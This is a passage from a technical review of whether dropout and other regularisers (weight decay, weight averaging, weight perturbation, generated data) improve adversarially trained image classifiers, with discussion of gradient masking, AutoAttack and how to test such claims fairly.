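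In the network with two hidden units, suppose that x = 1, a positive score is correct and the random mask keeps both units. With a drop rate of 0.5, the score is 2. An adversary that may change the mask for one unit can drop 3x, which lowers the score to −4, or −2x, which raises it to 6. It drops 3x, so the answer is wrong although the input has not changed.

Trying every mask would take too long in a real network, so Park and colleagues estimate how much the loss would change if they switched each unit on. They do this by multiplying the unit's output by the gradient of the loss with respect to that output. They then change the most influential units until they reach the limit.

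Their training loss adds a penalty for the prediction under the harmful mask to the ordinary loss under the random one. They also give a formula that combines this with adversarial training:

ordinary loss + λ₁ · loss under the harmful mask + λ₂ · loss on the perturbed input

The network processes the clean input with the harmful mask and the perturbed input with a random mask. As written, the formula uses the same random mask for the attack and for the loss the attack is meant to increase, much like FreeLB. But the adversary never chooses a mask and a perturbation together, so the formula does not cover their worst combination.

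Park and colleagues wanted to improve accuracy on ordinary test images, and their experiments on MNIST and CIFAR-10 measured this accuracy rather than robustness. As with ordinary dropout, a network can cope well with missing units and still be very sensitive to changes in its input.

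## Do other regularisers do better than dropout?

Rice and colleagues tested five standard remedies for robust overfitting, though not dropout, and found that only extra data clearly beat early stopping. Later researchers did better by combining remedies, especially weight averaging and large sets of generated images. Yang and colleagues' best robust accuracy with dropout on CIFAR-10 is lower than early stopping achieves alone, but the two experiments differ too much for a fair comparison. No one seems to have published a test of dropout in the strongest recent recipes.

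### Early stopping and five other remedies

Rice and colleagues used 1,000 held-out training images to decide when to stop, and compared early stopping with:

- an ℓ1 penalty, on the sum of the absolute weights
- an ℓ2 penalty, on the sum of the squared weights
- *cutout*, which blanks out a random square of each training image
- *mixup*, which blends two images and their labels, so that a picture that is 70% cat and 30% dog has those percentages as its target
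- *semi-supervised* training, in which an ordinary classifier labels 500,000 extra images, which then make up half of every batch.

They trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with PGD and used the best setting they could find for each remedy. The table gives their errors as accuracies. "Last" is the average accuracy over the last five epochs, except for early stopping, where it is the accuracy of the network chosen with the held-out images.

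| Remedy | Robust accuracy, last | Robust accuracy, best epoch | Clean accuracy, best epoch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early stopping | 53.1% | 53.3% | 81.8% |
| ℓ1 penalty | 47.0% | 51.4% | 84.6% |
| ℓ2 penalty | 44.8% | 53.6% | 85.1% |
| Cutout | 51.2% | 53.3% | 83.6% |
| Mixup | 50.9% | 53.7% | 81.0% |
| Extra images | 52.9% | 59.8% | 82.8% |

None of the five regularisers matched early stopping when training ran to the end. The network still overfitted with weak penalties, and strong ones closed the gap between training and test accuracy only by lowering both.

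(The ℓ2 figure of 44.8% is doubtful. An appendix gives 48.6% instead, and the paper calls ℓ2 the better of the two penalties, which is true only of the higher number. Both are well below 53.1%.)

At the best epoch, robust accuracy with cutout, mixup or the ℓ2 penalty was within half a percentage point of that with early stopping. Adjusting the learning rate helped slightly more. When Rice and colleagues cut it to 0.006 instead of 0.01 after epoch 100, the best robust accuracy rose from 53.3% to 54.0%.

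But their conclusion that regularisers add little to early stopping is about robust accuracy. At the best epoch, the network with the ℓ2 penalty was as robust as the early-stopped one and 3.3 points more accurate on clean images, and cutout improved clean accuracy by 1.8 points. These are single runs, and the test set determined which epoch was best, so the differences may be partly luck. Still, anyone hoping to improve clean accuracy with dropout may be able to do so with an ordinary ℓ2 penalty instead.

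Extra images gave the only large gain in robustness. The 59.8% robust accuracy is probably a little too high, because it comes from the best epoch of a run in which robust accuracy varied over a range of almost 10 points even after the training error had settled. Early stopping is still useful with extra data because the last epoch may be an unlucky one.

### Dropout against early stopping

The table below shows the CIFAR-10 results of Yang and colleagues, who used β = 6 for TRADES, alongside those of Rice and colleagues, who used a wide residual network. Each cell gives clean accuracy, then robust accuracy under ten-step PGD.

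| Experiment | PGD training | TRADES |
|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues, no dropout | 83.5%, 43.5% | 84.5%, 48.6% |
| Yang and colleagues, dropout | 85.2%, 43.1% | 84.7%, 52.3% |
| Rice and colleagues, last epochs | 86.6%, 48.6% | 85.0%, 49.4% |
| Rice and colleagues, best epoch | 86.1%, 56.8% | 84.1%, 55.0% |

Early-stopped PGD training is better on both measures than TRADES with dropout. (Rice and colleagues also give 55.9% for their TRADES network, apparently under the slightly weaker attack in the TRADES code.)

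But the two experiments had different baselines. Even after it had overfitted, the PGD-trained network of Rice and colleagues was 5 points more robust than the one that Yang and colleagues trained without dropout. The attacks are not the likely reason, because both took ten steps of nearly the same size within nearly the same ε. The training differed much more:

| | Yang and colleagues | Rice and colleagues |
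|---|---|---|
| Layers in the network | 40 | 28 |
| Epochs | 120 | 200 |
| Starting learning rate | 0.01 | 0.1 |
| Weight decay | None | 0.0005 |

Yang and colleagues point out that Rice and colleagues had not tried dropout, but Yang and colleagues did not compare it with early stopping either. A direct comparison would need only two sets of training runs on the same network, one with dropout and one without. Both would use weight decay, several random seeds and held-out images for choosing an epoch. Each run provides both a last network and an early-stopped one, so the two sets would cover all four combinations. Dropout would be worth adding if it improved the early-stopped network as well as the last one. If it improved only the last network, it would just be another way to avoid late overfitting.

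These figures may make early-stopped PGD training look slightly better than it is. *RobustBench*, a public benchmark of robust networks by Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, lists a network from Rice and colleagues with twice the usual width. Its reported robust accuracy was 58%, but it reached only 53.42% under AutoAttack. The original TRADES network, at half that width, reached 53.08%. So the claim that early stopping makes PGD training as good as TRADES is less certain under a stronger attack. The dropout networks would probably lose accuracy under AutoAttack too.

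### Penalties on the weights

Weight decay is the ℓ2 penalty in its usual form. At each update, besides following the gradient of the loss, the program multiplies every weight by

1 − η · λ

where η is the learning rate and λ is the strength of the decay. With the settings of Rice and colleagues (η = 0.1 and λ = 0.0005), the factor is 0.99995. An epoch has about 390 updates, so a weight that the loss does nothing to maintain shrinks by about 2% per epoch. After the first cut in the learning rate, it shrinks by only 0.2%.

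All the networks in the comparison of remedies started from this decay of 0.0005, and a stronger ℓ2 penalty hardly raised their best robust accuracy. Pang and colleagues raised the decay from 0.0001 to 0.0005 and gained almost 6 points of accuracy under AutoAttack. Most of the benefit therefore seems to come from raising the decay to about 0.0005, and the networks that Yang and colleagues trained did not get that benefit.

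A drawback of weight decay is that it can penalise two networks differently even when they compute the same function. For example, a hidden unit that passes on positive totals unchanged might have an incoming and an outgoing weight of 1. Doubling the first weight and halving the second leaves every output the same, but raises the sum of squared weights, which weight decay penalises, from 2 to 4.25.

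The *Fisher–Rao norm*, which Yin and Ruan use in their analysis of adversarial training, avoids this problem. Roughly, it measures how much the predicted probabilities would change if every weight grew by the same small percentage. In logistic regression, the squared norm for one example is

q(1 − q) · (Σⱼ xⱼwⱼ)²

where q is the predicted probability of one class. The dropout penalty that Wager and colleagues derived is proportional to

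q(1 − q) · Σⱼ xⱼ²wⱼ²

The only difference is that the Fisher–Rao norm adds up the contributions before squaring, while dropout squares each contribution first. Suppose two features both equal 1 and have weights of 3 and −2. Their contributions add up to 1, so the Fisher–Rao norm is the same as for a model with one such feature of weight 1. But an ℓ∞ attack can move the output of the two-feature model by 5ε, five times as far as that of the one-feature model. The dropout penalty is 13 times as large for the two-feature model, so here dropout favours the more robust model, while the Fisher–Rao norm does not distinguish them.

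Yin and Ruan use the norm to motivate an extra loss term on the network's raw output scores. They mainly aim to recover clean accuracy, and they report improvements to both PGD training and TRADES. Their method has no entry in the RobustBench tables, so it is hard to compare with the other remedies here.

### Averaging the weights

*Weight averaging* keeps a second copy of the weights, θ′, which follows the trained weights θ at a distance. After every update, the program sets

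θ′ ← τ · θ′ + (1 − τ) · θ

and uses θ′ for testing. Rebuffi, Gowal and colleagues (2021), in *Data Augmentation Can Improve Robustness*, used τ = 0.999 and batches of 512 images, which gives slightly under 100 updates per epoch. The weights from 10 epochs ago then count about 40% as much as the current ones, and those from 50 epochs ago count less than 1%.

Averaging makes a network more robust, but it does not stop robust overfitting. In these experiments, training continued for more than 130 epochs after the learning rate dropped. By the end, the average no longer included the best networks, only overfitted ones.

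Rebuffi and colleagues therefore expected averaging to work best alongside something that keeps robust accuracy from falling. They tried several augmentations, including mixup, cutout and *CutMix*, which replaces part of an image with part of another. Without averaging, mixup and CutMix prevented the fall late in training, but neither beat the best robust accuracy of ordinary random cropping, and mixup did worse. This agrees with Rice and colleagues' earlier findings.

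The order changed when all three methods used averaging. CutMix was then 3.06 points more robust than random cropping, and mixup was 0.91 points more robust. The best CIFAR-10 network reached 60.07% robust accuracy without outside data, 2.93 points above the previous record.

These gains are more convincing than those from dropout because Rebuffi and colleagues used early stopping for every network, included weight decay, and tested with AutoAttack and another strong attack. However, they trained only two networks per setting and kept the better one.

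Their explanation is that averaging works like an ensemble of networks from different points in training. An ensemble needs members that are equally good but make different mistakes. This fits the finding that networks from consecutive epochs of CutMix training had about the same overall accuracy but disagreed on individual images.

This matters for dropout because mixup seemed useless or even harmful until Rebuffi and colleagues combined it with averaging. Dropout might also help more with averaging, since it lowers accuracy on attacked training images and may slow the late decline. But dropout already approximates an average over many thinned networks, so the two methods may overlap. It is hard to guess which effect would be larger.

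### Perturbing the weights

Some researchers attribute the benefit of weight averaging to *flatness*, meaning that the loss stays low when the weights change a little. *Adversarial Weight Perturbation Helps Robust Generalization* (2020) introduces a method that trains for this directly. It adds an attack on the weights to the attack on the images:

min over θ of max over v of E [ max over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of L(θ + v, x + δ, y) ]

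Here v is a change to the weights, limited in each layer to a small fraction of the size of that layer's weights. For each batch, the program perturbs the images as usual, moves the weights by v in the direction that raises the loss, and computes the gradient at the shifted weights. It then removes v and applies the update to the original weights.

Suppose one set of weights has a loss of 0.10 that rises to 0.50 under the worst small change to the weights, and another has a loss of 0.12 that rises to 0.15. The first set is better by the objective of ordinary adversarial training, but the second is better by that of weight perturbation. Flatter solutions like the second may also do better on new images, although the method does not guarantee it.

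Dropout also disturbs the network, since removing a unit is the same as setting its outgoing weights to zero. But its changes are large and random, whereas weight perturbation uses small changes chosen to do the most harm. In RobustBench, the 34-layer network trained with weight perturbation has a robust accuracy of 56.17% and a clean accuracy of 85.36%. The original TRADES network, which has the same design, has 53.08% and 84.92%. The 3-point difference in robustness is about what Yang and colleagues gained from adding dropout to TRADES, but this one holds under AutoAttack. Other differences in training may account for part of it, because the two networks come from different papers.

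### Generated images

Extra images help most, even if they are generated. A *diffusion model* learns to turn random noise into images that resemble its training set. Researchers train one on the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images, use it to produce millions more, and train a classifier adversarially on a mixture of real and generated images. If the diffusion model can generate an image of a requested class, that class is the label. Otherwise, an ordinary classifier labels the image.

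The generated images contain no information from outside the original dataset, but they make memorisation much harder. A 400-epoch run on CIFAR-10 uses 20 million images, counting repeats, so few would repeat if they were drawn from a pool of 100 million generated images.

RobustBench has results for one large network, a wide residual network with 70 layers and a width factor of 16, with several kinds of data:

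| Data added to CIFAR-10 | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85.29% | 57.14% |
| Real images | 91.10% | 65.87% |
| Generated images (2021) | 88.74% | 66.10% |
| Generated images (2023) | 93.25% | 70.69% |

The first two rows come from *Uncovering the Limits of Adversarial Training against Norm-Bounded Adversarial Examples*, the third from *Improving Robustness using Generated Data*, and the last from *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training*. From the first row to the last, robust accuracy rose by 13.6 points and clean accuracy by 8, much larger gains than any of the regularisers above produced. The papers' training recipes differ in more than their data, so the data may not account for the whole improvement.

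Generated images also reduce the usual loss of clean accuracy. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared 186 robust networks with ordinary ones and reports 96.0% clean accuracy for an ordinary wide residual network with 28 layers and a width factor of 10. The same design reached 86.1% with early-stopped PGD training. The 2023 recipe with generated images raised this to 92.44%, closing more than half of the gap.

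### Do the leading recipes use dropout?

RobustBench is not much of a guide to the last two years, because its newest entry dates from 2024, as Bunzel noted in July 2026. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024) has the highest robust accuracy in its CIFAR-10 table for ε = 8/255, at 73.71%, with a clean accuracy of 93.68%. Bunzel instead ranks MeanSparse first, with 75.28% under AutoAttack. RobustBench lists MeanSparse at 73.10%, probably because Croce and colleagues report the lowest robust accuracy from any reliable attack, not just AutoAttack.

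The tables list each network's architecture and the two accuracies but not its regularisers, so they do not show whether it was trained with dropout or stochastic depth. The benchmark's rules allow both methods in training, since they exclude only networks that behave randomly at test time.

Judging by their architectures, the leading ImageNet entries probably use random dropping more often than the leading CIFAR-10 ones. Nearly all the leading CIFAR-10 entries are wide residual networks, which often have an optional dropout layer that is off by default. Most of them may well have trained without it, though only their code can settle this. The top ImageNet entries are transformers and modern convolutional networks, whose usual recipes for ordinary training include stochastic depth. *MIMIR* holds first place, with 59.68% robust accuracy at ε = 4/255, and also reports that drop rates significantly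 affected the robustness of a different transformer.

### Is there any overfitting left to treat?

On CIFAR-10, extra data seems to remove the late fall in robust accuracy, which disappeared when Rebuffi and colleagues added 500,000 images with machine-generated labels. If dropout helps mainly by delaying that fall, it should add little when training already uses millions of extra images.

Weight perturbation improved robust accuracy less when networks were also trained on extra images. Without extra data, TRADES with weight perturbation scored 3.1 points higher than plain TRADES. *Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness* (2019) used extra images without weight perturbation and reached 59.53%. A network of the same design trained with both reached 60.04%, only half a point higher, and its clean accuracy was 1.4 points lower.

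However, weight averaging still improved robustness in the run with 500,000 extra images, where robust accuracy did not fall late in training. A method that works like an ensemble can therefore help even without robust overfitting, and dropout might too.

A generalisation gap can also remain without a late fall. The best CIFAR-10 network still misclassifies about a quarter of attacked test images, and RobustBench does not list accuracy on attacked training images, which would show how much of that error is overfitting. In the 2023 recipe with generated images, going from the 28-layer network to the 70-layer one raised robust accuracy from 67.31% to 70.69%. The smaller network may have lacked capacity, in which case dropout would probably harm it. But in Li and Li's experiment, increasing network size helped even without underfitting.

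Dropout may have more room to help on ImageNet. According to Bunzel, 29 of the 30 robust ImageNet networks in RobustBench used no extra data, and Rice and colleagues found that robust ImageNet networks got much worse with further training.

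## How can a real gain from dropout be told from a weak test?

Robust accuracy is the share of images on which the attack fails. It rises when a network becomes harder to fool, but also when the attack becomes weaker. Yang and colleagues found that dropout raised the robust accuracy of TRADES on CIFAR-10 by 2.4 to 3.7 points, and a weak attack can easily produce a difference of that size.

### Gradient masking

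A network has *gradient masking* when its gradients give an attacker little help in finding adversarial examples that exist nearby. Catastrophic overfitting is one example, and extreme confidence is a simpler one. Suppose there are two classes and the correct one leads by 3 in the network's raw scores, which gives it a probability of 95%. Multiplying every score by 100 doesn't change any predicted label, so the network is exactly as easy to fool as before. But the wrong label now has a probability of about 10⁻¹³⁰, which 32-bit arithmetic rounds to zero. The gradient of the loss is then also zero, so PGD never leaves its starting point.

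A weak attack can make a network look more robust than it is. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, tested a published CIFAR-10 network whose gradients were nearly all zero. An improved version of PGD lowered its accuracy only slightly, from 81.3% on clean images to 79.7%, but a more varied set of attacks lowered it to 40.2%.

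Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, examined nine defences from a single conference and found that seven relied on gradient masking. They broke six of the seven completely and the other partially. They also list five warning signs:

- A one-step attack does better than a multi-step one.
- An attack that doesn't use the network's gradients does better than one that does.
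- An attack with no limit on the perturbation still fails on some images.
- Random sampling finds adversarial examples where the gradient attack finds none.
- A larger ε does not make the attack more successful.

Any of these is a good reason to distrust a result, but their absence is only weak evidence that the result is real. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) object in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* that researchers had begun to treat the list as a sufficient test, although it does not cover every case of masking.

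### What AutoAttack adds to PGD

Ordinary PGD uses a fixed step size, which someone has to choose. It also usually works by increasing the cross-entropy loss, and this fails for very confident networks. Croce and Hein designed AutoAttack to avoid both problems. Its *Auto-PGD* starts with steps of 2ε and checks its progress at set intervals. If fewer than three quarters of the recent steps raised the loss, or if the best loss has stopped improving, it halves the step size and returns to the best point so far.

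They also propose a different loss, the *difference of logits ratio*:

−(z_y − z_other) / (z₁ − z₃)

Here z_y is the raw score of the correct class, z_other is the highest score of any other class, and z₁ and z₃ are the highest and third-highest scores overall. If the scores are 5, 3 and 1 and the first class is correct, the loss is −(5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = −0.5. Multiplying all the scores by 100 leaves the loss at −0.5, so extreme confidence no longer makes the gradient vanish.

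AutoAttack runs four attacks and counts an image as robust only if all of them fail:

- Auto-PGD on the ordinary loss
- Auto-PGD on a version of the new loss that aims at nine wrong labels in turn
- FAB, which looks for the smallest change that produces each of those labels
- Square Attack, a random search of up to 5,000 queries that uses no gradients.

Croce and Hein applied AutoAttack to 49 published networks that always give the same output for the same input. In all but one case, robust accuracy was lower than the original paper had reported, and in 13 cases it was lower by more than 10 points.

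A weak attack can distort comparisons between networks because it overstates the robustness of some more than others. Switching from Auto-PGD on the ordinary loss to the full AutoAttack lowered the measured robust accuracy of Mądry and colleagues' network by 0.7 points, the TRADES network by 2.2 and Rice and colleagues' network by 3.6. Rice and colleagues' lead over Mądry and colleagues therefore shrank by almost 3 points, about as much as dropout added to TRADES.

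For these three networks, the attack that aims at nine wrong labels came within 0.3 points of the full AutoAttack result by itself. This is encouraging for the TRADES gains reported by Yang and colleagues, which held up under a similar attack. Results for single-step training are more doubtful. In *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025), a single-step method had a robust accuracy of 51.31% under 50-step PGD but 42.43% under AutoAttack. Vivek and Babu used seven-step PGD to measure the 46% they reached with scheduled dropout, so that figure could also fall by several points under AutoAttack.

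AutoAttack is still the usual standard. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026) describes it as widely considered the most reliable benchmark. Croce and Hein, who introduced it, present it as a minimum test for a new defence rather than the strongest possible attack.

### TRADES runs that only look robust

TRADES can produce gradient masking by chance. Li, Liang and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Overestimation and Instability in TRADES*, trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100 several times with identical settings and different random seeds. Two of the runs ended as follows:

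| Run | Clean | 10-step PGD | Square Attack | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regular | 53.63% | 24.41% | 24.26% | 20.27% |
| Unstable | 55.93% | 28.72% | 12.15% | 10.42% |

The unstable run is about half as robust as the regular one, but it seems better on both clean and robust accuracy when tested only with PGD. If the unstable run had used dropout and the regular one had not, dropout would have seemed to add 2 points of clean accuracy and 4 of robust accuracy.

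The gradient-based attacks in AutoAttack also missed most of the problem. Each left the unstable network with about 19% accuracy, and only Square Attack brought it close to the final figure. A gradient-based attack that targets every wrong label, like the one Yang and colleagues used, could therefore miss the problem too.

Li and colleagues called a run unstable if its accuracy under PGD was at least 8 points higher than under Square Attack. With a learning rate of 0.1 on CIFAR-100, they counted this many unstable runs out of ten:

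| β | Batches of 128 | Batches of 256 | Batches of 512 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 3 | 10 | 7 | 0 |
| 6 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

A lower learning rate also reduced instability. With β = 3 and batches of 128, all ten runs were unstable at a rate of 0.1 and none at 0.01. Instability was less common on datasets with fewer classes. On CIFAR-10, with batches of 256, one run in six was unstable with β = 1 and none with β = 3 or 6. Yang and colleagues used β = 3 and 6 in their dropout comparison, with a starting rate of 0.01 on CIFAR-10, so instability probably does not explain their gains on that dataset. But Li and colleagues did not test whether dropout itself makes unstable runs more common.

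The likely cause is the TRADES penalty, which compares the network's predictions on a clean image and on its attacked version. A network can lower the penalty by giving similar predictions throughout the allowed region, or by making the attack miss the places where its predictions differ. In the unstable runs, accuracy on attacked training images sometimes rose above accuracy on clean ones, which should not happen with a working attack.

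Li and colleagues detected the problem by calculating how much more the attack could raise the loss within its allowed range if the slope stayed the same. This quantity is zero once an attack has fully converged, and it jumped when a run became unstable. Adding random noise to the images in the next ten batches restored normal training, with about 24.5% accuracy under PGD and 20.0% under AutoAttack. Some runs also recovered without intervention.

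### Dropout without adversarial training

A gain from adding dropout to adversarial training would be less surprising if dropout alone made networks robust, but the evidence mostly suggests that it doesn't. In *Stochastic Activation Pruning for Robust Adversarial Defense*, Dhillon, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues (2018) trained a 20-layer network on CIFAR-10 with various drop rates and attacked it with FGSM. The networks with dropout were no more robust than the one without, whether dropout was on or off during the test. This null result is fairly convincing even though FGSM is a weak attack, because a weak attack is more likely to create a false gain than to hide a real one.

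elShehaby and Matrawy (2026), in *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS*, found much the same in a very different setting. Their networks look for malicious activity in internet traffic and have between one and five hidden layers. A drop rate of 0.5 made no clear difference to how often FGSM, PGD and a close relative of PGD succeeded. The attacks succeeded slightly less often against the deepest network with dropout, but the 95% confidence intervals overlapped heavily. Those intervals probably pool results for different attacks, radii and numbers of input features, which would make them wide enough to hide a small, consistent effect.

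Their main claim needs more caution. They recommend replacing adversarial training with a shallow network that has a moderate number of inputs and uses ReLU units, which output zero when their summed input is negative. They attribute the advantage of ReLU to gradient masking. If they are right, an attack that doesn't use gradients might remove much of that advantage, but they did not try one.

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2018) reported in *Defensive Dropout for Hardening Deep Neural Networks under Adversarial Attacks* that training on CIFAR-10 with a drop rate of 0.5 and testing without dropout cut the success rate of FGSM from 32.5% to 15.9%. But the attack took only one step and had to produce a particular wrong label, so it could easily fail even against a network that is not robust.

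### Dropout left on at test time

Wang and colleagues propose *defensive dropout*, which keeps dropout on when the network is in use. They train with the drop rate that gives the best clean accuracy, then raise the test-time rate while clean accuracy stays within an agreed limit. On MNIST, with a rate of 0.3 in training and 0.5 in testing, the success rate of the Carlini–Wagner attack fell from 100% to 13.89%, while clean accuracy fell by only 0.8%.

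Dhillon and colleagues propose *stochastic activation pruning*, a defence that drops small outputs more often than large ones. In each layer, it makes a fixed number of random draws, selecting units with probability proportional to the absolute size of their outputs. It drops the units it never selected and scales up the others so that each unit's average output stays the same. With outputs of 6, 3 and 1 and three draws, the units survive with probabilities of 94%, 66% and 27%. Because large outputs usually survive, the method works on a trained network without retraining.

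Both defences make the gradient random, which makes a simple attack less reliable. In the earlier example with two hidden units, an attacker who used one random mask moved the wrong way a quarter of the time. The attacker can correct for this by averaging the gradient over many masks at every step, which gives the right direction for the network's typical behaviour. In that example, the estimate has the wrong sign about 17% of the time with 10 masks and about 0.3% with 100.

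Wang and colleagues describe an attacker who knows the drop rates and takes gradients from sampled thinned networks, but they don't mention averaging many of these gradients at each step. They attribute the success of their defence, defensive dropout, to the gradients' large variance. Averaging reduces this variance, so the defence would probably do much worse against a stronger attack that used averaging.

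Averaging alone was not enough to break activation pruning. Dhillon and colleagues had already averaged over 10 masks per step in a multi-step attack with ε = 4 on the 0–255 scale, and their pruned network kept 76.7% accuracy, compared with 31.0% for the original. But the attack took only four steps. Adversarial examples made with the original network lowered the pruned network's accuracy further, to 50.8%, which was a clear warning that the direct attack was weak. Dhillon and colleagues attributed the difference to noise in the attack on the pruned network, which is a reason to improve the attack rather than trust the defence.

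Athalye and colleagues also averaged over 10 masks, but ran their attacks for at least 100 steps. They also fixed a numerical fault that made gradients explode when the program divided by numbers close to zero. Accuracy fell to 9% at ε = 0.015, almost the same radius as before, and to 0% at ε = 0.031. Even when they counted an attack as successful only if the network was wrong all ten times, accuracy at ε = 0.031 was below 10%.

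AutoAttack's version for random networks averages 20 gradients at each step. Croce and Hein used it on nine cases from published work on randomised defences, and robust accuracy fell by more than 10 points in seven of them.

These objections don't apply to dropout used only in training. Once dropout is off, the network gives the same output for the same image every time, so there are no masks to average over and the standard AutoAttack applies. The network can still have gradient masking for other reasons, as the unstable TRADES runs did. If a programmer forgets to put the network in evaluation mode before the test, dropout stays on and PGD will overstate the network's robustness.

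### A fair test

A convincing test of dropout in adversarial training would have five parts:

1. **Turn dropout off for the test.** Passing the same image through the network twice should give identical outputs.
2. **Use AutoAttack on both networks**, with the same ε and test images. A large gap between PGD and Square Attack in either network is a sign of gradient masking.
3. **Train with several random seeds.** If both sides varied as much between runs as scheduled dropout did on CIFAR-10, three runs of each could reliably detect only a gain of about 3 points. It also helps to report every run, because an average can hide an unstable one.
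4. **Choose the epoch on held-out images.** PGD is fast enough for this, but with TRADES it may favour an unstable epoch, so the chosen network needs a check with Square Attack as well.
5. **Give the baseline the same care.** It needs early stopping and a weight decay chosen with as many trials as the drop rate.

The two main studies of dropout in adversarial training met few of these conditions:

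| Condition | Yang and colleagues | Vivek and Babu |
|---|---|---|
| Dropout off for the test | Probably | Yes, the rate had already reached zero |
| AutoAttack | No, but a multi-targeted attack | No, but several other attacks |
| Several seeds | No | Yes, three on CIFAR-10 |
| Epoch chosen on held-out images | Unclear | Unclear |
| Early-stopped baseline with tuned weight decay | No, and no weight decay | No, the FGSM baseline had collapsed |

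AutoAttack appeared in March 2020, at about the same time as both studies, so its absence from them is understandable. This gap is also the easiest to fill, since anyone with the saved networks could run AutoAttack without retraining. The missing baseline is more serious, because adding it requires new training runs and could remove the gain even if every attack in the original tests was strong enough.
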